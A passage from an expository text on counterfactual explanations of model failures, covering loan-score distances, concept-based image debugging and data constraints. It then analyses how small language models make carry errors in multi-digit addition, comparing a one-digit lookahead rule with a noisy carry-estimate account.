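Here *f* is the model, *x* is the original input and *y* is the model's output for *x*. The edited input is *x*′, and the desired output is *y*′. The distance *d* measures the size of the edit.

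The choice of distance affects the explanation. Suppose a loan score has to rise by 10 and depends on two features with comparable scales, A and B. Each unit of A adds 2 to the score and each unit of B adds 1. If distance is the sum of the changes, the smallest edit raises only A, by 5. If it is straight-line distance, the smallest edit raises A by 4 and B by 2, because √(4² + 2²) is about 4.5, which is less than 5. B therefore appears in only one of the explanations, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Sandra Wachter and colleagues preferred the sum, with each change divided by the feature's typical spread, because it tends to leave most features unchanged.

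Many methods replace the strict condition with a penalty. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives this version:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) + λ*d*′(*f*(*x*′), *y*′)

The second term measures how far the output is from the desired one, and λ sets the weight of that distance. Suppose the distance is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, and the smallest edit that gets the loan has size 3. The total is then λ for the unchanged application and 3 for the edited one. If λ is less than 3, the search returns the original application and so provides no explanation.

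With either formula, the nearest successful application might be impossible, such as one from a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A plausibility limit confines the search to inputs that could occur, for instance by keeping *x*′ close to the training examples. A feasibility limit confines it to changes that somebody could make. Applicants need the feasibility limit because they can't act on advice to be three years younger. An engineer explaining a failure often does better without it, because the engineer should know if the system would have been right about a younger applicant.

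### Aiming for the right answer

When the original output is wrong, getting a different output is not enough, because it may be wrong too. The natural target is the right answer, which can change when the input is edited. For example, an adder that carries only from the units column gives 302 for 147 + 255 instead of 402, but changing one of the numbers also changes the correct sum.

| Edited sum | Adder's answer | Right answer | Digits changed |
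|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 256 | 303 | 403 | 1 |
| 247 + 255 | 402 | 502 | 1 |
| 147 + 245 | 392 | 392 | 1 |
| 201 + 201 | 402 | 402 | 5 |

The search should look for an edited input *x*′ that the model gets right, so the condition is *f*(*x*′) = *t*(*x*′), where *f*(*x*′) is the model's output and *t*(*x*′) is the right answer for *x*′. Accepting any change in output would let in 147 + 256, which the adder still gets wrong. Requiring the output 402, the right answer to the original sum 147 + 255, would let in 247 + 255, whose right answer is 502. The smallest edits that meet the condition include 147 + 245, which needs no carry from the tens. The adder drops that carry, so this edit is a good clue to the fault. The search could also require the right answer to stay the same, but the edit would then have to change five digits and would be harder to learn from.

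Checking whether an edit turns failure into success requires knowing the right answer for every edited input. A calculator can supply it for sums. For photographs, researchers usually keep the original label as the right answer and allow only edits that should not change it, such as brightening a picture of a zebra.

### From features that go with errors to edits that remove them

It helps to know which features to edit. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2021), Singla, Nushi and colleagues looked for visual features whose presence or absence goes with a higher error rate. They studied ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They described the photographs using features from a second network, trained to resist adversarial examples, because people recognise such features more easily. For each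 class of object, they picked the 20 features that carried the most information about whether the classifier failed, and fitted a small decision tree to separate failures from successes.

The classifier got 30.85 per cent of purses wrong. Among purses that scored low on a feature resembling a buckle, the error rate was 41.79 per cent, and this group contained 64 per cent of the errors on purses. These figures put the error rate for the other purses at about 21 per cent. The method also works on false alarms. When the classifier labelled a dog a Rhodesian Ridgeback, it was wrong 20.93 per cent of the time overall, and 31.84 per cent of the time when the picture lacked a feature resembling a dog collar.

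A collar has nothing to do with a dog's breed, but a buckle is a real part of many purses, and the classifier may rely on it too heavily. Singla and colleagues leave it to people to tell these cases apart. They also call their analysis correlational, because they never added a buckle to a purse. Purses without buckles may differ in other ways, such as being softer and less regular in shape, and those differences could cause the errors. The features also come from the second network, so the failing classifier might not use them.

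Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, came closer to an experiment. They assembled a library of 170 concepts, such as stripes, snow and blurriness. For each concept, they ran 100 images with it and 100 without it through the classifier, then fitted a boundary between the two sets of activations in a late layer. Moving an image's activations at right angles to the boundary represents adding or removing the concept. Their search, slightly simplified, is:

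minimise *L*(*y*, *h*(*a* + *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ)) + α(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|) + β‖*w*‖

Here *y* is the correct label, *a* is the failing image's activations, each *c* is the direction for one concept and each *w* is the amount added. The rest of the network, *h*, turns the altered activations into an output. The loss *L* is small when that output gives the correct label a high probability. The α and β terms replace the distance, and α pushes most of the amounts to zero so the explanation names only a few concepts. Limits on each *w* keep the change plausible, because the search cannot add a concept the image already has or add more of a concept than any training image contains.

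In one example, a classifier labelled a zebra as an African hunting dog. Adding stripes or removing polka dots would make the correct label more probable.

To test the method on errors with a known cause, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers on animal photographs with a planted flaw. In one, every training picture of a dog contained snow, so the classifier failed on dogs without snow. The method ranked the planted concept among its top three for 95 per cent of the misclassified images, averaged over the 20 classifiers. Testing one concept at a time did almost as well, at 91 per cent, while picking concepts at random would have done so for 2 per cent. When the method was applied to the same images with a classifier that lacked the flaw, it identified the planted concept only 4 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the answers depend on the classifier and not just on what is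 missing from the picture.

Another test used a classifier of 114 skin conditions that was right only 20 per cent of the time. For one condition, allergic contact dermatitis, the training data had 259 images of the lightest skin and 24 of dark skin. In 23 of 24 errors on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would have helped most. Allowing only feasible changes would have excluded this explanation, since nobody can change a patient's skin type, but it points to the shortage of dark-skin images in the training data.

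The method can identify only concepts in its library. If the true cause is missing from the library, the method tends to return a similar concept or one that often occurs with the cause. It also edits activations rather than photographs, so a shift along the "stripes" direction may not have the same effect as painting stripes on the animal.

### Explaining low confidence with a better picture

*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025) produces whole edited images that aim for a high "competency" score rather than the correct label. This score combines the classifier's confidence with an estimate of how closely the image resembles the classifier's training data. The method therefore addresses why the classifier is unsure, which is a related but different question from why it is wrong.

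One study compared five ways of raising the scores of low-scoring images, using pictures from a simulated lunar landscape and photographs of German speed limit signs. Each data set had 600 such images, 100 for each of six known causes: an unfamiliar object or sign, altered brightness, altered contrast, altered saturation, noise, and pixelation. The most reliable method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it. It adjusts the code step by step until the rebuilt image scores highly, while keeping it close to the original code. This succeeded for 98 per cent of the lunar images and all of the signs. Because the autoencoder has learned to rebuild images like those in the training data, the result often lacks the original flaw. For example, an astronaut disappears from the landscape, or an overexposed sign becomes darker.

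Pohland and Tomlin then asked Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model that accepts images, to explain the low score, first with the original image alone and then with the edited one beside it. They checked by hand whether each explanation named the true cause. The table gives the percentage of correct explanations, using edited images from the autoencoder method just described.

| Cause | Lunar, original only | Lunar, with edited image | Signs, original only | Signs, with edited image |
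|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object or sign | 8 | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 1 | 10 | 4 | 21 |
| Contrast | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Saturation | 1 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Noise | 6 | 73 | 10 | 64 |
| Pixelation | 91 | 85 | 98 | 81 |
| Average | 19 | 36 | 19 | 30 |

The benefit was less even than the averages suggest. Noise accounts for about two thirds of the net gain on the lunar images and more than four fifths on the signs. Without edited images, Llama may have been doing little more than answering "pixelation" every time, which would get all the pixelated images right and give an average of 17 per cent.

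After fine-tuning on a few thousand images paired with explanations, the same model needed no edited image to name the cause correctly in 98 per cent of lunar images and almost all sign images. Adding an edited image made the lunar results slightly worse. The edited images were therefore useful mainly when the model had no training in these six causes. The experiment does not show how much they would help when the causes of a failure are not known in advance and there are no examples to train on, as may happen in practice.

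### Data constraints

A different approach starts from the training data. If all the training examples satisfy some condition that the failing input violates, changing the input to meet it might remove the failure.

*ExTuNe* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three training examples, each a pair of numbers: (1, 10), (2, 20) and (4, 40). In every pair, the second number is ten times the first. A new input, (10, 100), satisfies this constraint but is far from the training data, while (3, 12) is nearer but breaks it. A model could have learned to use ten times the first number in place of the second, because the two are always equal in the training data. It would then treat (3, 12) as if it were (3, 30).

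ExTuNe finds such constraints by looking for weighted sums of the features that hardly vary across the training data. It then replaces features of the new input with their training averages and checks whether the input still breaks the constraint. A feature gets a responsibility of 1/(*M* + 1), where *M* is the smallest number of other features ExTuNe must replace before replacing this one makes the input satisfy the constraint. In the example, the averages are about 2.3 and 23.3. Replacing either number alone gives (2.3, 12) or (3, 23.3), and both still break the constraint. Replacing both numbers satisfies it, so each has a responsibility of one half.

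Changing 12 to 30 would be enough, so this repair is not the smallest one. More importantly, it shows only that the input now satisfies the constraint. We have to run the model again to find out whether its answer is now right.

*DataExposer* (Galhotra, Fariha and colleagues, 2021) looks for changes to a whole data set that turn a system's failure into success. It compares a data set on which the system works with one on which it fails, and lists the properties that differ, such as the range of a column or the correlation between two columns. It then changes the failing data set to match the working one in a single property, runs the system again, and keeps the change if a malfunction score falls. It repeats this until the score is acceptable, then tries leaving out each change to see which were necessary.

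Galhotra and colleagues tested a system that predicts heart disease from medical records. When they converted patients' heights from centimetres to inches, the system missed 71 per cent of the patients who had the disease. Their program found 86 properties that differed between the working and failing data sets. It tried the range of heights first, and rescaling the heights reduced the share of missed patients to 30 per cent.

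In another case, a program that classifies texts as positive or negative got 9 per cent of film reviews wrong and 100 per cent of tweets. The tweets were labelled 4 for positive and 0 for negative, but the test used 1 and −1. Converting the labels to 1 and −1 reduced the error rate on tweets to 36 per cent. The mismatched labels caused this part of the failure, since the program's classifications of the tweets had not changed. The remaining gap between 36 and 9 per cent needs another explanation.

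The method assumes that the true cause is among the properties the investigator can list and alter. It also assumes that when a failure has several causes, fixing any one of them improves the score even if the others remain. The second assumption can fail when the score is only pass or fail, as happened with the shopping receipt.

### The objection from adversarial examples

In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described images that people could not tell apart from ordinary photographs but that neural networks confidently misclassified. Adversarial examples like these are found in the same way as counterfactual explanations, by searching for the smallest change to the input that alters the output. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating the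 two are equivalent, and derives limits on how much their results can differ.

Finding the smallest edit that makes the system succeed is not enough to explain a failure if the search can return a faint pattern of noise that means nothing to anyone.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two replies. First, they argued that work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances, which spread the change over many pixels. Browne and Swift answer with an experiment by Jiawei Su and colleagues, who found that changing a single pixel could fool a network in most cases. Even an edit this simple explains nothing. Second, Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial images are not real possibilities, but the images still work when printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

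Browne and Swift think the difference lies in whether the changed feature means something to people. A loan applicant understands what income is and learns something from hearing that a higher income would have secured the loan, but nobody learns anything from hearing that a photograph would have been classified as a building if one pixel had been redder. They don't require the feature to be a legitimate reason. If a hiring decision would have been different for someone of another race, that explains the decision, though it also discredits it.

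For images, they suggest looking for meaningful quantities inside the network. In their invented example, the network would have labelled the image a car if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They doubted that enough such neurons could be found, since some respond to things as unrelated as cats and cars. The concept directions of Abid and colleagues are one way to get such explanations without a separate neuron for each concept.

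Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, or it would be no use for an attack, whereas a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. His example is a perfect classifier of handwritten digits. A search can still start from a 3 and find the most similar image that the classifier labels 9. That image is a counterfactual, but since the classifier is never wrong, it really is a 9 and no adversarial example exists. He also defines a counterfactual as the nearest input with a different output, while an attacker can use any input that is near enough.

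He argues against Browne and Swift that adversarial examples also occur with meaningful features. In his example, someone gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Other researchers have also produced informative counterfactual images without using high-level concepts. He thinks the noise patterns arise because the training data covers only a tiny fraction of possible images. The nearest image with a different label is therefore probably very different from the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such images.

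Freiesleben's is the better of the two definitions of adversarial examples, and the perfect classifier is a good argument for it. But it doesn't help much with explaining failures. Suppose a classifier labels a zebra a dog, and the search finds an invisible pattern of noise that changes the label to "zebra". The new label is correct, so the edited image is not adversarial by his definition, but a person looking at it learns no more than from a single-pixel attack. The false claim about pets is adversarial, yet it reveals a fault that the bank would want to know about. Browne and Swift's requirement therefore matters more for explaining failures.

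Pohland and Tomlin's results support this. One of their methods adjusted the pixels directly and raised the competency score for 80 per cent of the lunar images and 98 per cent of the signs. Of the five methods, it made the smallest edits by their measure of visual similarity, but it often left the flaw in place, and people could not always see what had changed. The autoencoder methods made much larger changes and were better at correcting the flaw.

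Even an invisible edit shows one change that would have made the classifier succeed, and that the classifier depends on something people do not notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such patterns can be useful clues in the training data that humans don't use. The edit is still a poor explanation, because someone who cannot describe what changed cannot predict which other images will fail.

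### Which faulty decisions an edited input can reveal

Someone who wants to challenge a bad decision needs evidence of a fault. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that how well counterfactuals provide this evidence for a fully automated decision depends on what went wrong.

Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. If a job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has grounds to demand a review. But a search for the smallest change may not find this counterfactual. In one example, the smallest change that gets an applicant named Kenji the job is another year of experience, although being white would also have been enough. Limiting the search to feasible changes makes the problem worse, because it excludes race, sex and age. Changes to these are useless as advice,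 but a person often needs to know about them to challenge a decision.

Checking each protected feature separately is not enough. A system might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, or 1,023 for ten features.

A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital system that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is a vegan. This could be reasonable for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the reasoning doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, the prediction would have been different" shows which pattern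 the model relied on, but it takes medical knowledge to see that the pattern fails in his case.

Huang and Grote propose addressing both kinds of fault by letting people test changes of their own choosing, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The number of queries would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information.

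Errors in the data or in a calculation are harder to find this way. In Huang and Grote's last example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the figure on file is wrong. Suppose the file has 48 per cent, the true figure is 35, and the limit is 43. The model has processed the number it received correctly. If the explanation is "you would have been approved with a ratio of 43 per cent or less", Aisha will realise that something is wrong. If it is about the size of her deposit instead, she may never find out. Huang and Grote recommend showing applicants the data on file and asking whether it is correct. The bank can then correct the figure and rerun the application to see whether the decision changes.

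## From single changes to a rule that predicts new failures

An adder that drops a carry gets 147 + 255 wrong and 147 + 245 right. From this pair we know that changing 255 to 245 would have prevented the error, but not whether the same adder will get 246 + 155 right. To predict that, we need a general relation between the digits and the error. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, preprint, February 2025) proposes one for Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024 that had to write the answer straight after the equals sign, without intermediate steps.

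### Looking one digit ahead

On paper, people add from right to left, because each column may carry into the column on its left. A language model writes the answer from left to right, so when it writes the 4 of 402, it has not yet written the 0 or the 2. Baeumel and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry from only the next column to the right, and picks at random when that column doesn't determine the carry.

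To state this exactly, number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units, and let *k* be how many numbers the sum contains. The correct procedure is:

*t*ᵢ = the sum of the *k* digits in column *i*
*c*ᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(*t*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ) / 10⌋, with *c*₀ = 0
*s*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ) mod 10

Here *c*ᵢ is the carry into column *i* and *s*ᵢ is the digit of the answer. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number, and "mod 10" keeps only the last digit. The rule replaces the true carry with a guess:

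*ĉ*ᵢ = ⌊*t*ᵢ₋₁ / 10⌋ or ⌊(*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *m*) / 10⌋, with equal probability

The first option assumes that the next column receives no carry, and the second assumes that it receives the largest possible carry, *m* = ⌊9*k* / 10⌋. This maximum is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add to 13. The two options for the carry into the hundreds, ⌊13/10⌋ and ⌊14/10⌋, are both 1, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the correct answer, 440.

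In 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, so the carry into the hundreds is ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 without a carry from the units and ⌊10/10⌋ = 1 with one. If the units are ignored, the first digit is about equally likely to be 3 or 4. The correct digit is 4, because the units add to 12 and their carry raises the tens to 10.

In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the hundreds digits add to 6 and the tens digits to 28. The carry into the hundreds is either ⌊28/10⌋ = 2 or ⌊31/10⌋ = 3, so the first digit is 8 or 9 with equal probability. The correct sum is 901.

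When adding two numbers, 9 is the only sum of the tens digits that leaves the carry into the hundreds undetermined. With four numbers, nine sums do: 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29.

### What-if answers

The rule covers every edit to 147 + 255, including edits that nobody has tried on a model.

| Sum | Tens digits add to | First digit under the rule | Right first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
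| 147 + 252 | 9 | 3 or 4 | 3 |
| 147 + 355 | 9 | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| 147 + 245 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 147 + 265 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 147 + 245 + 100 | 8 | 4 or 5 | 4 |

Changing the units digit from 5 to 2 changes the right answer but not the model's choice. The model's first digit doesn't depend on the units digits, even when the tens digits add to 9 and the correct first digit does depend on them. Raising or lowering a tens digit removes the problem.

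The last row is the most surprising. Adding 100 to a safe sum leaves the units and tens digits unchanged, but with three numbers the units can carry 2 into the tens, so a tens sum of 8 no longer rules out a carry into the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues do not test this pair, but it would make a good test because few people would expect the extra 100 to matter without having seen the rule.

### Testing the rule on new sums

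The idea for the rule came from probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover a quantity from a model's activations. Just before Mistral and Gemma wrote the hundreds digit, probes could recover that digit accurately and the tens digit less accurately. At every layer, they recovered the units digit less than 24 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Llama-3 writes three digits as a single token, and probes could recover all three.

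Baeumel and colleagues conclude that Mistral and Gemma don't use the units at this point. The evidence for that is weak, because a model could represent the carry without having computed the units digit. A units digit of 2, for example, can come from 7 + 5, which produces a carry, or from 1 + 1, which doesn't.

A better test used five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The table gives the percentage of first digits that each model got right.

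| Kind of sum | Example | Guessed carry | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Tens send a carry themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| Tens digits add to 9, units send a carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 0 or 1 | 77 | 81 |
| Tens digits add to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 0 or 1 | 71 | 86 |

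The rule correctly identifies the two hard sets, but it predicts 50 per cent on both, and the models did much better. A bias towards or against carrying in doubtful cases can't explain this. If a model ignored the units and carried in 70 per cent of doubtful cases, it would score 70 per cent on the fourth set and 30 per cent on the fifth. However often it carried, the two scores would add up to about 100. Mistral's add up to 148 and Gemma's to 167, so both models must use the units to some extent.

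The models' wrong answers also have a pattern. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Baeumel and colleagues report that a model that starts 246 + 155 with a 3 tends to continue to 391, not 301. They attribute this to the later digits compensating for the first error by bringing the total closer to the correct answer, 401. A simpler possibility is that the model never adds the carry from the units, which would also give 391.

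Llama-3 writes a three-digit answer as a single token, so Baeumel and colleagues tested it on six-digit numbers, whose sums it writes as two three-digit tokens. If it looks one digit ahead, the first token should depend on the hundreds digits but not on the tens or units. The thousands digit should therefore be right in 111,721 + 111,435, where the hundreds digits produce a carry on their own, and unreliable in 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add to 9 and the carry comes from the tens. Accuracy on the thousands digit did drop sharply in sums of the second kind. But there was no matching set in which the hundreds digits add to 9 and receive no carry, so a simple tendency not to carry could produce the same drop.

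### Checking the predicted accuracy

The rule also predicts how often a model should get the first digit right overall. Two digits can add to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18. Eighteen of these determine the carry, and for the other one the model has an even chance of guessing it, so Baeumel and colleagues predict an accuracy of (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4 per cent. They call the match with the measured results almost exact: on 5,000 addition problems, Mistral scored 94.6 per cent, or 97.5 with a solved example in the prompt, and Gemma scored 97.1 without the example and 98.0 with it.

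But the 19 sums are not equally likely. Only one pair of digits adds to 0, while ten of the 100 pairs add to 9. If the digits are uniformly distributed, the probability of a sum of 9 is 0.10 rather than 1/19, and the rule predicts 95.0 per cent. For *k* numbers, with *k* at most ten, the last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, and *k* − 1 of them leave the carry undetermined, so the predicted accuracy is 1 − (*k* − 1)/20. Neither version of the paper makes this correction. The observed scores in the table are for the hundreds digit, without a solved example.

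| Numbers in the sum | Prediction in the paper (%) | Corrected prediction (%) | Mistral (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |
| 6 | 77.3 | 75.0 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| 8 | 66.4 | 65.0 | 43.6 | 15.8 |

For four numbers, the correction moves the prediction closer to both models' scores. For two numbers, it brings the prediction close to Mistral's score without an example but leaves the other three scores 2 to 3 percentage points above the prediction. Those higher scores are a problem because Baeumel and colleagues present the rule's accuracy as an upper bound on what such models can do.

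A model with one-digit lookahead could do better than a coin toss by always choosing the more common carry. When the tens digits of two numbers add to 9, the units digits produce a carry only 45 per cent of the time. Never carrying in such cases would raise overall accuracy to 95.5 per cent, or about 96 per cent without the sums above 999, which Baeumel and colleagues excluded. Gemma was more accurate than that, which again suggests that it uses the units digits.

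When adding four numbers, a model that looks only one digit ahead can still score 95.1 per cent if it always makes the best choice. This is because the units almost never carry the 3 that a tens sum ending in 7 needs to reach the next multiple of ten, and nearly always carry at least the 1 that a tens sum ending in 9 needs. Both models scored far below 95.1 per cent, so looking only one digit ahead can't fully explain their errors.

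The five small sets can be used to estimate how much of the problem the rule explains. Mistral got about 26 per cent of the doubtful sums wrong, and doubtful sums make up a tenth of all sums, so they should lower its accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. The original prediction gave the same loss (1/19 × 0.5) by coincidence, because it assumed that doubtful sums were about half as common as they are and errors on them about twice as common. Mistral actually lost 5.4 points without an example. If the small sets are representative, about half of its errors have some other cause.

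### Larger models and other operations

Baeumel and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that the models do worse than the rule predicts when adding between 8 and 11 numbers, and suspected that such sums are rare in the training data. They did not know whether larger models look further ahead, or whether the rule extends to other operations, such as subtraction.

The November version addresses the question about size by replacing Gemma-7B with two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and adding Llama-3-70B. On the thousands digit of six-digit sums, Llama-3-70B got 79 per cent right with no carry, 67 per cent when the hundreds digits produced the carry, and 48 per cent when the carry started further right. Accuracy drops where the rule predicts, but the model also got about a fifth of the easiest digits wrong, so it clearly has other problems too.

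Gemma-2-9B is harder to reconcile with the rule. It scored 98.8 per cent on the first digit when adding two numbers, and 99.2 per cent when given an example, so its error rate was at most a quarter of the corrected prediction. It got 94 per cent right when the tens digits added to 9 and the units produced a carry. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that it tends to carry in uncertain cases. That would make it do badly on the matching set without a carry, but it got 80 per cent of those right.

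They also tested the rule inside this model. They ran it on 347 + 231, whose answer starts with 5, but replaced the values of certain neurons associated with the tens digit with those from a run on 347 + 482, where the tens digits produce a carry. On average across 200 such pairs, the probability of writing 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points and that of writing 6 rose by 48.8. This is good evidence that the next column influences the first digit through these neurons, but it doesn't show that columns further right have no influence.

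*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) compared the 100 most important neurons for each digit position in addition and subtraction and found an overlap of only 9 to 20 per cent. A rule about carrying may therefore not hold for borrowing, even in the same model.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a rival account in which every later column counts, but only approximately. They define the carry potential, Φ, as the next column's sum divided by 10, plus the following column's sum divided by 100, and so on. For 147 + 255 this is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. Rounding Φ down always gives the correct carry. They propose that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ, and that an error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number:

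P(error) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

Here δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, and *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. Errors should therefore be common when Φ is near a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. Wen and colleagues found this pattern when Qwen3-4B, another small open model, added three ten-digit numbers. The best fit had σ = 0.05 and an *R*² of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit.

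The two accounts predict different results for some sums. The last column below shows the formula's results for short sums with σ = 0.05. This value is only illustrative, because it comes from a different model and much longer numbers.

| Sum | Φ | Chance of error, one-digit rule | Chance of error, noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 1.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 140 + 250 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 147 + 252 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
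| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 149 + 259 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |
| 161 + 240 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |

On the noisy account, the units digits matter even when the tens digits add to 9, and errors can also occur when the tens digits add to 10. Averaged over all possible units digits, the formula gives an error rate of 27 per cent when the tens digits add to 9, close to Mistral's 26 per cent. The match may be a coincidence, but a noisy estimate can at least produce an error rate well below 50 per cent, which a coin toss can't. It would also leave accuracy at 97 per cent or more on the three easy sets, because few of their sums have a Φ close to 1. The results on those sets therefore don't favour either account, but results on sums like 161 + 240, where the tens digits add to 10, would.

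The one-digit rule may be a rough version of the noisy one. A difference of 1 in the next column's sum changes Φ by 0.1, and a difference of 1 in the column after that changes it by 0.01. Noise of 0.05 blurs the second difference but leaves the first mostly distinguishable. Wen and colleagues found that σ grows to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five, and at 0.25 even the next column is unclear. This might explain why accuracy falls below the one-digit prediction as sums get longer. The noisy account is deeper by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard because it makes a variable of the estimate's reliability, which the one-digit rule treats as a background condition.

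Wen and colleagues also intervened on the model's activations. Changing a correct 4 with Φ = 1.62 to a 5 took a push of about 0.5 towards a higher carry, while changing a wrong 5 with Φ = 1.96 to the correct 4 took a push of only 0.1 towards a lower carry. In a separate experiment, they rebuilt each digit from two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry, and got 86.7 per cent of digits right. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0 per cent, while substituting the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 per cent. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the carry, as both accounts require.

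The same pattern of errors appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, but it did not extend to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) fitted the formula to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers and got an *R*² of −1.74, a worse fit than assuming the same error rate everywhere. The multiplication errors followed a different pattern. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity (odd or even) in 92.7 per cent of cases, against 44 per cent by chance.

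Researchers also disagree about whether models calculate sums. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found column sums and signs of a carry in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which suggests that they do. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) concludes that they match patterns instead. The one-digit rule is compatible with either view because it only describes which digits affect the answer. A model that had memorised the usual carry for each pair of tens digits would satisfy it as well as one that calculated the carry.

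### Carries in the large models of 2025

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model added 10,000 pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits, with instructions to write only the answer. All of them became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

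Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 per cent of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent by GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a "close carry" error, the first wrong digit is too high by 1 when the column to its right totals 9, or too low by 1 when that column totals 10. In a misalignment error, the answer begins like the sum of the two numbers with one shifted sideways.

Far larger models still have trouble with carries, but the share of errors that involve carries varies by model. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, whereas most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments, which neither account of the carry predicts. GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits.

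The close-carry category is also wider than the one-digit rule. Answering 11 + 19 with a number in the twenties counts as a close carry error, even though the units add to 10, which determines the carry. The noisy account allows for this error because Φ is exactly 1. Bie and colleagues also found that each close carry seemed to go wrong independently with the same probability. A constant error rate therefore fits close carries fairly well, although it did not fit the Tower of Hanoi results.

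### Rules with a stated coverage

A rule of this kind is more useful if we know how many cases it covers and how reliable it is on them. In 2018, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced Anchors, a method that measures both. An anchor is a set of conditions on the input that nearly guarantees the model's output, whatever the other features are. Its precision is how often the model gives that output when the conditions are met, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet them. The method looks for the anchor with the widest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision, such as 95 per cent.

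"The tens digits add to 9" would make a poor anchor for failure in Mistral. It covers 10 per cent of two-number sums, but Mistral gets only about 26 per cent of those wrong. "The tens digits do not add to 9" is a much better anchor for success. Combining the results for ordinary sums with those for the five sets gives it a coverage of 90 per cent and a precision of about 97 per cent.

An anchor lists conditions that are enough to keep the output the same when other parts of the input change. It does not show what would happen if one of those conditions changed, which someone trying to repair a failure needs to know. However, there is an exact connection between anchors and these counterfactuals.

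### Sets that fix an output and sets that can change it

Suppose a system outputs 1 when "*x*₁ and (*x*₂ or *x*₃)" is true and 0 otherwise, where each feature is 0 or 1. At the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Two minimal sets of features are enough to fix it:

- {*x*₁, *x*₂}, because *x*₃ then makes no difference
- {*x*₁, *x*₃}, because *x*₂ then makes no difference

Two minimal sets are enough to change it:

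- {*x*₁}, because setting it to 0 gives 0 straight away
- {*x*₂, *x*₃}, because setting both to 0 gives 0, while setting only one does not

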